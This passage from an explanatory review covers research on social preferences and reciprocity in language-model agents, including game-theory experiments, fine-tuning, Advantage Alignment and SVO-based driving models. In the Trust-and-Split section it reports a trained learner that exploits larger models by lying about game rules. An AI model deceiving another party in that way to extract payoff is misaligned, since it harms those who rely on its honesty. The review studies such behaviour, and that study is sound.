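These reductions are less impressive when compared with random play. In the zero-end game, a player who tossed a coin at every step came closer to human behaviour than all but two of the models with an assigned SVO. In the fair-end game, five of the eight models came closer than the coin-tosser. Part of the improvement may have occurred because the default models were too consistent, so any mixture of behaviours would have brought them closer to people.

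The averaging may also make the models look worse than they are. The human figures come only from games that reached each step, while the model figures include SVO profiles that would usually have stopped earlier. Suppose half of all players always take and half always pass. The rate of taking averaged over all players is 50 per cent at every step, but only those who always pass reach a second turn, so the rate among players still in the game at that point is zero.

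A better sign that the instruction worked is that the models' choices varied with the assigned angle. The researchers' fitted curves, which pool all eight models, imply these chances of taking:

| | Zero-end, 0° | Zero-end, 45° | Fair-end, 0° | Fair-end, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 33% | 12% | 31% | 10% |
| Step 3 | 79% | 43% | 78% | 26% |
| Step 6 | 90% | 93% | 59% | 28% |

Step 6 is the clearest test because B no longer has to guess what A will do. In the zero-end game, passing hurts both players, and models at either angle rarely passed. In the fair-end game, B should always take at 0° and always pass at 45°. The models followed the general meaning of the instruction, passing more often at 45° than at 0°, but they did not apply the weight it implied. Even at 0°, they passed about two-fifths of the time, giving up 40 points each time.

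GPT-5.4 Mini matched people most closely in the fair-end game, but it usually failed the comprehension test that human participants had to pass. It almost always gave the wrong answer when asked what B receives if A takes at step 3. A model can evidently reproduce human rates of cooperation without reading the payoff table correctly.

### Measuring the models' own orientation

Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the slider measure without assigning an SVO. Scores were higher on average when the model predicted a participant's choice than when it chose as a participant. GPT-5.4 scored as selfish when choosing and as prosocial when predicting. This is weak evidence of instability, because the two tasks differ and a selfish model could correctly predict that most people are generous.

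Listing the same nine allocations in reverse lowered the average score, though the order should not matter. Gemma and GPT-5.4 Nano became less prosocial, while GPT-5.4 became more so. A model's own score also did not predict how it played the Centipede game by default. The slider therefore predicts these models' behavior poorly, although in people its scores are stable and modestly predict cooperation.

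The models could make choices that roughly fit a stated preference, but their responses on the slider gave no evidence of a stable preference of their own. That may be enough for a researcher simulating a varied population. It is less useful for an agent that acts alone for long periods, because its concern for others then depends on the prompt and on how the model interprets the prompt in each new situation.

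### Training on an explicit utility function

Fine-tuning might produce a more lasting preference. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) tried this in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They began with GPT-4o, an older model that cooperated in nearly every game whatever the payoffs. Its cooperation stayed high whether the prompt told it that it was selfish or moral. The Centipede results were different, perhaps because those models were newer or because their prompts included specific past choices.

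The researchers trained one selfish and one moral version, using the function

value = (1 − κ) × (own payoff if others act as expected) + κ × (own payoff if the other player follows the same strategy)

The selfish version has κ = 0, and the moral version has κ = 1/2, which gives equal weight to self-interest and to Immanuel Kant's question of what would happen if everyone acted this way. The other player's payoff doesn't appear in the function, so the moral agent has a λ of zero. It transforms its payoffs according to a norm, without direct concern for the other player.

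Each version learned from 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. In one example, the payoffs are T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34, and the agent is equally likely to move first or second. The examples give the agent the average expectations of people in an earlier experiment, who expected 33 per cent of others to cooperate as first movers, 28 per cent to cooperate after the first mover cooperated, and 11 per cent to cooperate after the first mover defected. The table compares two strategies.

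| Strategy | Expected payoff | Payoff if both follow it | Value at κ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, but never return cooperation | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate first, and return cooperation | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |

The selfish agent should choose the first strategy and the moral agent the second. Both agents cooperate when they move first, so an observer can't tell from that move alone which function an agent has.

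Lu and colleagues then tested the models on six versions of the game.

| | Cooperates first | Returns cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Selfish version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral version | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The moral agent also responded to payoffs, returning cooperation only 32 per cent of the time in the one game where exploitation gave the pair a higher total than mutual cooperation. This fits the function, because an agent equally likely to be in either role would average 50 points if everyone exploited cooperators and 45 if everyone returned cooperation.

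The selfish agent, however, always cooperated first, even though defection was more profitable in all six games given its stated beliefs about the other player. The researchers suspect that it was trained on too many examples in which cooperating first was the right answer.

Its selfishness also transferred poorly to games it had not trained on. In a trust game, where one player decides whether to share the gains from the other's investment, it shared 55 per cent of the time, although keeping everything always earned more. In an ultimatum game, where one player can reject the other's proposed split, it always refused an offer of 15 points, even though refusing earned it only 10. The moral agent accepted that offer only 2 per cent of the time, though accepting also scores higher under its function.

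The researchers estimated the utility function that best described each agent's choices across all three games. The selfish agent should have had a κ of 0 and no guilt about being ahead, but its estimated κ was 0.17, higher than the original GPT-4o's 0.05, and its guilt weight was 0.22. The moral agent's estimated κ of 0.41 was closer to its target of 0.5, but it also had a guilt weight of 0.44, which was not part of its training target.

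In a final test, pairs of agents set prices as competing sellers. The competitive equilibrium price was 1.47, and the price that maximized joint profit was 1.93. When the prompt emphasized competition, the moral agents often charged slightly less than 1.47. This is good for customers but contradicts the function, because a seller who asks what would happen if both charged the same price should move towards 1.93. The agents may have learned a general association between morality and low prices.

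Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a third method in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They measured the difference in a small Llama model's internal activity between generous and selfish prompts, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered a neutral prompt. They derived the difference from a game about giving money away, but it also changed the model's choices in other games. In a trust game, adding it raised the average investment from 16 to 43 per cent of the model's money, and subtracting it lowered the average to 3 per cent. Adding it also made the model demand larger offers in an ultimatum game. An altruist would accept small offers, since refusing hurts both players, so the change seems to have strengthened a norm of fair division, not only increased λ.

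### Estimating preferences and errors together

In all these studies, a choice can reflect a mistake as well as a preference. In the public goods game described earlier, giving a token lowers the player's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the other three players' combined payoff by 1.2. A model that gives the token 40 per cent of the time might be selfish and careless, or it might have a λ of 0.4 and choose more carefully but still sometimes give even though keeping the token has a slightly higher value.

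Changing the payoffs is one way to distinguish these explanations. If the benefit to others doubles to 2.4, the selfish model should still give 40 per cent of the time, while the caring model should now give about 77 per cent under the usual statistical rule for noisy choices.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) extended this approach in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They estimated how much weight a model put on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, together with how consistently the model chose, how far it planned ahead, how much it discounted the future, how often it repeated its last action and how often it chose at random.

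Three models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, played a public goods game, a game about preventing a shared loss and a game about managing a common resource. Each game had 500 scenarios with different payoffs and partners. The models also answered 15 sets of questions like those researchers use to measure people's preferences.

Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally in the questionnaires (a λ of about 1), but their estimated λ in the games was close to zero. Poor planning cannot fully explain the gap, because it remained in final rounds, where there was nothing left to plan for. A developer who relied on the questionnaires would have greatly overestimated the concern for others that the models showed in the games.

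The researchers then described 24 sets of priorities in ordinary language. Models told to care only about themselves behaved very differently from models told to care only about their partner, as intended. Finer distinctions often disappeared. Instructions meant to give money a weight of 1/3 or 1/2 produced average estimated weights of 0.47 and 0.48 in the games. A model told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.98 in the shared-loss game but 0.42 in the common-resource game.

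Preferences estimated from a model's play in one game generally matched those estimated from another game better than questionnaire estimates did, especially for money and the environment. A description of a model's preferences and errors in one game, used without adjustment, usually predicted its choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that it followed its instructions perfectly.

But the estimates depend on which motives and errors the researchers included. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that more than one combination of preferences and errors may explain the same choices. They also told each model exactly how its partner would behave. A model facing an unfamiliar partner might refuse to cooperate because it expects to be exploited, and an analysis that ignored this expectation could mistake the refusal for selfishness.

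## Language-model agents that meet defectors

A language model may meet a partner that has no concern for it. If the model values the partner's payoff whatever the partner does, the partner can easily exploit it. The main alternative is reciprocity, in which an agent cooperates with partners that cooperate and stops when they stop. Reciprocity can sustain cooperation even among selfish agents, provided they expect to meet again.

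### How reciprocity replaces concern

In Game A from the section on the prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), an agent with a λ of 1 always cooperates, even after repeated losses, because it values its partner's points as much as its own. A selfish partner can therefore defect in every round and score 5 points each time, while the agent scores 0.

Tit for tat, the simplest reciprocal strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Suppose a selfish player facing this strategy defects once and then returns to cooperating. The player gains T − R at once. In the next round, tit for tat defects while the player cooperates, so the player loses R − S. If δ is the probability of another round, defecting doesn't pay when

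δ ≥ (T − R) / (R − S)

This fraction equals the threshold for λ against a cooperator, which is 2/3 in Game A. A player with concern counts the partner's loss directly, while a player facing tit for tat suffers an equal loss one round later. A high enough chance of meeting again can therefore replace concern as a reason to cooperate.

Reciprocity doesn't remove the poor equilibrium in which everyone defects, because a player facing someone who always defects still does best by defecting. Reciprocity also depends on an uncertain ending, because selfish players who know which round is the last will defect in it, and therefore in each round before it, as in the Centipede game.

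Language models not trained for these games don't seem to cooperate out of reciprocity. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally cooperated more than people over 100 rounds. People cooperated more with a fixed partner than with changing partners, as reciprocity predicts, but models cooperated slightly less with a fixed partner. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models in a public goods game. The models gave more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not give less in the last round, even when the prompt identified it.

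*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37 per cent for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. According to Teo, the models in that benchmark switched to defection in the last round. An agent that cooperates with every model it meets will therefore sometimes face one that is almost certain to defect.

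### Three ways to train an agent

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, compared concern and reciprocity by training models in three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

- A repeated prisoner's dilemma used the payoffs of Game A. The researchers labelled the choices A and B to make the game harder to recognise.
- In an item-splitting game, players divided hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 points to each player. Both players knew all the values. They made their claims at the same time, and if the claims exceeded the supply, each player received a proportional share.
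- In Trust-and-Split, players divided ten coins, worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. A private hand of rock, paper or scissors determined who valued them more. Each player sent one message before making a claim, so a player could lie about its hand.

The researchers first trained each agent on its own reward, in games against copies of itself. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began by earning more than greedy players would, then lost that advantage during training. In Trust-and-Split, agents told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

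They also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards, which is the same as setting λ to 1. In Trust-and-Split, these agents averaged 49.9 points a round with each other, out of a maximum of 50. Against greedy agents they averaged 17.5, while their partners averaged 50.6. The agents trained on the summed reward would have earned more by claiming every coin, since two greedy agents get 27.5 each.

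#### How Advantage Alignment works

The third method, Advantage Alignment, takes into account that the other agent is learning too. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent's usual result, and ordinary training favours actions with a high advantage. Advantage Alignment also considers the action's advantage for the other agent:

credit for an action = own advantage + w × other's advantage

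The weight w depends on how well the agent did in earlier rounds:

w = βγ × (γ × own advantage one round ago + γ² × own advantage two rounds ago + …)

β sets the strength of the effect, and γ, a number below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. If β is 1, γ is 0.9 and the agent had an advantage of 0.5 in each of two earlier rounds, w is 0.77. If both advantages were −0.5, w is −0.77.

The method assumes that the other agent tends to choose whatever gives it the highest reward. The agent therefore encourages helpful behaviour by helping the other agent afterwards, and discourages harmful behaviour by hurting it afterwards. The weight w resembles a λ that rises after the other agent helps and becomes negative after it does harm. But the agent still aims to maximise its own reward, so it has no lasting concern for the other.

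### Who cooperated and who was exploited

Piche and colleagues then paired the different kinds of agent. The table shows average points per round, with the first agent's score first. In the item-splitting game, the cooperators and defectors followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators were the agents trained on summed rewards, and the defectors were the agents trained on their own rewards.

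| Pairing | Item splitting | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment agents lost little to defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with each other and with constant cooperators. Against constant defectors, they lost the first round and then defected.

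The averages understate the method's scores in successful runs, because two of the eight training runs in each splitting game ended in greedy play. If those two runs scored the same as pairs of defectors, the other six averaged about 119 points in item splitting and 46 in Trust-and-Split, much closer to the maximum.

The failed runs may also explain some of the exploitation of cooperators. If the failed agents treated cooperators as ordinary defectors did, the successful agents earned about 43 points to the cooperators' 44 in Trust-and-Split, which is hardly exploitation, but they still earned about 131 to the cooperators' 114 in item splitting. Only an agent with enough concern for its partner has a reason not to exploit one that never retaliates.

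A harder test is whether a new learner can exploit a trained agent. Piche and colleagues trained selfish learners against fixed opponents. In Trust-and-Split, a learner began exploiting GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. Another learner exploited GPT-5 Nano in a similar way, although they ran that test only once. Both opponents used low reasoning effort. Learners facing Advantage Alignment agents found no such weakness and learned to cooperate.

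Prompting a model to play tit for tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the splitting games. Training without the extra term led to greedy play in every run. These experiments show that selfish agents can learn to cooperate if their training accounts for how others respond.

The method has so far worked only with Qwen 2.5 models. With the same settings on Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed answers. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, though the finished agent doesn't need them.

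### Free riders in larger groups

Reciprocity is harder in a group because a player who stops contributing to a public good hurts the other contributors as well as the free rider. Punishment can target the free rider alone, but the punisher usually has to give up some of their own payoff.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a language model play 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, each copy chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, a player could spend a token to take three from another player or give another player one.

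| Player | Average contribution | Share giving 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

People in an earlier experiment with a similar design gave 18.3 tokens on average. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

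The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that these models struggle to cooperate, and o1-mini's outputs often included the argument that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in training. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort. The figures for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each come from a single run.

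Results from newer models weaken the general claim. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models in six games, including several versions designed to reason first. On a scale from 0 (best for the group) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium), the reasoning versions were an estimated 0.02 closer to the selfish end. The uncertainty range runs from −0.07 to 0.11, so reasoning could have a modest effect in either direction.

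### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

A model may contribute reliably without responding to the situation. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested for this with a collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player can give 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund has not reached 120 units by the end, then with probability p everyone loses whatever they kept.

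A player who gives an equal share of the target keeps 20 units. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps an average of 40 × (1 − p). The group therefore does best by giving nothing when p is below 1/2 and by exactly reaching the target when p is above 1/2.

When playing with copies of themselves, four of the five models gave about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Grok 4.20 usually gave far more. Four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk. The table shows the models' average contributions, including those from games in which the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered.

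| Model | No risk | No risk, own cash only | 10% risk, own cash only | 90% risk, own cash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Contributions at zero risk help nobody, so concern for others can't explain them, just as it can't explain why people give to computers in public goods games. When instructed to be selfish, Claude and Gemini stopped giving at zero risk but still gave about 20 units at 10 per cent risk, where giving nothing would have left them with 36 on average. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. When the researchers asked which strategy earned more, several models answered correctly, but their play barely changed.

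The models did not reliably reciprocate either. Huynh and colleagues had each model play with five scripted partners. Before the outcome was certain, Claude gave 14.2 units when its partners always gave the maximum and 7.7 when they gave nothing, as a conditional cooperator might. The other four models gave more when their partners gave nothing, partly because the outcome of those games took longer to become certain. Qwen and Grok each gave more than 11 further units after the target had become impossible to reach.

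Mixed groups also failed in ways that groups of identical models did not. All-Gemini groups always reached the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded, because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round and the others had left no margin for a missed contribution. Generous partners also led to free riding. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents.

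### When users copy whatever earns most

People who use AI agents may switch to whichever model or instruction earns more. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They told each model to be either collective or selfish, then had it describe a strategy and turn the description into code. This produced 9,216 strategies, which could play in groups of up to 256 without further calls to the models.

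The agents played 20 rounds of a public goods game, a collective-risk game or a common resource game. They saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, so they couldn't reward or punish individual players. In the public goods game, Claude and GPT groups did badly when fewer than about 40 per cent of their members had collective instructions. Gemini groups did better because even Gemini's selfish strategies often cooperated until near the end.

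The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of higher earners. The next table shows the results after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0 per cent for the worst possible total to 100 per cent for the best.

| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
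| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In small groups, some collective users happen to play only with one another, earn a lot and attract imitators. This almost never happens in a group of 64. Players also lose more by cooperating in larger groups. In the public goods game, contributing one token leaves a player 0.5 tokens worse off in a group of four and 0.97 tokens worse off in a group of 64, because less of the token comes back.

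Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population can have the opposite effect if the groups stay small. In a population of six agents, copying favoured Qwen, which contributed less than its groupmates. At 90 per cent risk, groups then reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when models were chosen at random. With 30 agents mixing in groups of six, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. An agent that earns more than its groupmates by giving less can still fall behind agents in more successful groups.

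### Forgiving mistakes

Another weakness of strict reciprocity is that it treats accidental defections as deliberate. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates and they take turns defecting. In Game A, each then averages 2.5 points instead of 3. If a second mistake turns an intended cooperation into a defection, both defect from then on and earn 1 point a round, unless one of them cooperates by mistake.

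Klapwijk and Van Lange (2009), in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations*, studied such accidents, which they call noise, in an experiment with people. Participants took turns delivering parcels in a virtual city with a partner that was really a computer program. Each second on the road earned whoever was delivering €0.60 and cost the other €1.40. The money was hypothetical, but it gave participants chances in a prize draw. A participant therefore needed a λ of at least 0.43 to prefer a fast delivery for the partner's sake. Roadblocks sometimes delayed the program by seven seconds.

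The researchers measured cooperation as the number of seconds left from a limit of 25, and participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, with 204 people, noise reduced cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner but had no significant effect on cooperation with a partner that always delivered quickly. In the second, with 122 people, the researchers compared tit for tat with a generous version that delivered four seconds faster than the participant had.

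| Partner | Cooperation without noise | Cooperation with noise | Trust without noise | Trust with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 15.1 | 13.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Tit for tat | 13.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

Generosity clearly protected trust. The evidence that it protected cooperation is weaker, because noise lowered average cooperation by a similar amount with the generous and tit-for-tat partners. But under noise, cooperation rose over the nine rounds only with the generous partner. A longer experiment could show whether the gap between the partners keeps growing.

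### Combining concern with reciprocity

Klapwijk and Van Lange interpret tit for tat as MinDiff, because it returns what it receives, and generous tit for tat as MinDiff combined with concern for the partner or for the pair's total. Generous reciprocity therefore mixes the two designs, and a designer has to decide how much generosity is safe.

Suppose an agent in a long series of Game A forgives each defection with probability g. A selfish partner gains 2 points by defecting once and loses 3 if the agent retaliates. The partner doesn't benefit from defecting as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so the agent can forgive up to a third of defections. If two agents each forgive a third of defections, an accidental defection leads to an average of two retaliations before one of them forgives.

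The agent can forgive more defections when its partner has some concern for it. If the partner has a λ of 1/3, defecting gains it only 1 point after it counts the agent's loss. Retaliation takes away 7/3 points, so the agent can forgive up to four-sevenths of defections. A λ of 1/3 would not be enough for cooperation in a single round of this game, but it leaves much more room for mistakes in a reciprocal relationship.

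This extra tolerance is safe only if the partner has that concern. A selfish partner facing an agent that forgives four-sevenths of defections could alternate between defecting and cooperating and average about 3.4 points, instead of the 3 it would get by always cooperating, while the agent would average only 1.9. The agent should start with the lower rate of forgiveness and raise it only as it learns that its partner has that concern.

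Advantage Alignment could be adapted similarly by adding a small constant to w. The constant would give the agent a reason not to exploit harmless cooperators, while the part that depends on past rounds could still turn w negative against a persistent defector. Piche and colleagues tested reciprocity and summed rewards separately, without accidental defections, so their results don't show whether this mixture would train reliably.

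In large anonymous groups, an agent also needs some way to tell who defected. Willis and colleagues suggest adding reputations, communication or limits on what agents can do.

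## Machines that deal with people

A designer can set an artificial agent's concern weight but not a person's, so a machine that deals with people has to estimate from their behaviour how much they care about others. It also has to allow for the possibility that they care less about a machine than about another person.

### Inferring a driver's concern from movement

A driver who slows down to let another car merge gives up a little time to save the other driver more. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, treat such encounters as social dilemmas. Each driver in their model maximises

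utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward

where φ is the driver's SVO angle. Suppose braking costs a driver 2 units of reward and gains the merging driver 5. The driver should brake if λ is at least 0.4, an angle of about 22°.

The rewards depend on factors such as delay, comfort and the distance between cars. The values of these rewards are not known in advance, so the researchers estimated them from recordings of human driving by looking for the rewards that made the recorded movements most likely.

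To estimate another driver's angle, the program predicts the path the driver would take at each possible angle and treats an angle as more likely the more closely its path matches the real one. It then calculates a Nash equilibrium in the cars' planned movements, which gives a forecast for the other cars and a plan for the automated one. It repeats these steps as new observations arrive.

The researchers tested the forecasts on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101.

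| Model | Squared error in position, relative to the first model |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.00 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.95 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each encounter | 0.82 |
| Game with angles updated during the encounter | 0.75 |

Schwarting and colleagues report this as a 25 per cent improvement. About a fifth of it comes from modelling the merge as a game, and the rest from SVO. Because the measure squares the errors, a 25 per cent reduction means predicted positions were typically about 13 per cent closer to the real ones.

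The best model let a driver's angle change within seconds. In one merge, the driver in the main lane looked selfish at two seconds, more prosocial at five, when he or she dropped back to open a gap, and selfish again once the other car was in. A lasting disposition doesn't change that fast, so the estimated angle seems to describe what a driver is doing at that moment. This is useful for prediction, because a car that has started to make room will probably continue. It is much weaker evidence that the driver slowed down out of concern for the other driver.

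The same problem affects the finding that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. A merging driver is running out of lane and has more to lose by waiting. If the estimated rewards understate that urgency, it will appear in the model as a lack of concern for the other driver.

Schwarting and colleagues tested left turns across oncoming traffic only in simulation. Two selfish cars drove on, then a third, altruistic one slowed down and the automated car turned through the gap. In a simulated merge, the program's estimate of another car's angle, which measures how considerate its driver is, was unreliable until the two cars began to get in each other's way. By then, the automated car already needed the estimate to decide how to drive.

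#### Driving models from 2025

Researchers have since used SVO to predict traffic and to generate it. *SocialTraj* (2025) adds the angle to a diffusion model, which produces predicted paths by gradually removing noise from random ones. It assumes that a driver's preference stays constant over short periods, whereas Schwarting and colleagues got their best results with changing angles. *Generative Modeling for Adversarial Lane-Change Scenarios* (2025) uses angles approaching −90° to represent hostile drivers.

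*SocialDriveGen* (2025) criticises the use of a single angle because it cannot distinguish a selfish driver, who values their own safety but not other people's, from a reckless one, who values neither. Its reward function therefore weights concern for self and concern for others separately. Because drivers also want to reach their destination, a reckless driver will risk a crash to save time, while a selfish one may give way to protect themselves.

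*SocialDriveGen* also argues that drivers can care only about each other's safety and comfort, since they usually don't know where others are trying to go. This claim is too strong for merging, where a turn signal or an ending lane makes the other driver's goal obvious.

### Exploiting a cooperative machine

Predicting whether people will give way to a car is harder if they treat automated cars differently from human drivers. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested for such a difference with participants recruited through an American online labour market. Each participant played one game once, with either a person or an AI agent that cooperated as often as people did.

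In their Trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chose between 70 points each and taking 100 and leaving the first player with nothing. The prisoner's dilemma used the same numbers (T = 100, R = 70, P = 30, S = 0). In Chicken, T was 100, R was 70, S was 20 and P was 0. In the stag hunt, two hunters got 100 each, a lone hunter got nothing, and a player who didn't hunt always got 50. Each point was worth two cents.

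The table gives the λ that a player needs in order to cooperate with someone who is sure to cooperate too, followed by what participants did and expected.

| Game | λ needed | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 0 | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 0.43 | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
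| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.43 | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 0.6 | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 0 | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from AI as from people, so distrust does not explain why they cooperated less with it. The gap was clear only in games where cooperating required some concern for the other player. When cooperation was also the selfish choice, participants treated the AI much as they treated people. We would expect this if people apply a lower λ to machines.

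The evidence that people cooperate less with AI than with humans is strongest for the second player in the Trust game, who already knew that the first player had cooperated. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that people will not cooperate more with AI.

Karpus and colleagues also designed a game in which the other player took a risk that could not earn it anything extra, which made the move unmistakably kind. The participant then chose between two stars for each player and four for themselves, with each star worth 50 cents. Forty-three per cent of participants shared when their partner was a person, compared with 22 per cent when it was an AI. Participants who exploited the AI also reported less guilt.

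Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, says in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that automated cars will cause traffic jams of their own if nobody lets them join the traffic.

#### Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played the same games earlier.

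| Game | Country | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust, second player | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |

The data show that exploitation of machines is weaker in Japan, but they do not support the researchers' conclusion that it is absent there. Japanese participants still returned the AI's cooperation somewhat less often than a person's, and the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. The difference between the countries is clear only in the Trust game.

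Guilt may explain part of it. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5. But participants gave these ratings after choosing, so the ratings don't show that guilt would have restrained anyone. The AI's points went to nobody, so people in Japan who cooperated with it gave up money without helping anyone, as people do when they contribute to a public good shared only with computers.

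### Warmth, competence and fairness

An agent's own SVO also affects how people judge it. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) trained agents to play Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins. Each coin earns its collector 1 point, but collecting a coin of the other player's colour also takes 2 points from that player. A player therefore needs a λ of at least 1/2, or an angle of about 27°, to leave the other's coins alone. The researchers gave some agents an angle of 0° and others 45°, and made half of each group clumsy by replacing half of their moves with random ones.

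In the first two studies, 200 people played with all four agents. In the third, 301 people played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone.

People saw the 45° agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, rating them 2.52 compared with 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 4 in the first study. Warmth also predicted choices better than the participant's own score did. In the third study, each extra point of warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would play with the agent again.

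Competence had no clear effect on that choice, and in the first two studies people preferred agents that seemed less competent. This may be because a skilful selfish agent takes more of their coins. Participants liked the clumsy selfish agent better than the skilful one.

Self-interest may explain some of the preference for warm agents. The third study used a version of the game with 2 points added to every payoff, so participants earned 2 points whenever their partner collected a coin of its own colour, and nothing when it collected one of theirs. A participant who cared only about money therefore had a reason to keep a considerate partner. McKee and colleagues adjusted for the participant's score, but a score from one minute of play only roughly predicts what someone would earn with the same partner in future.

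A description of an agent can have a similar effect to its behaviour. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) gave 400 Americans ten tokens each. Participants could send any number to another player, who would receive three times as many and could return some. They sent an average of 6.3 tokens to a player described as wanting what was best for the participant, whether human or AI. When the player was described as wanting what was best for itself, they sent an average of 4.9 tokens to a human and 3.5 to an AI. The tokens were worth only a penny each. A company could also easily describe a selfish agent as friendly.

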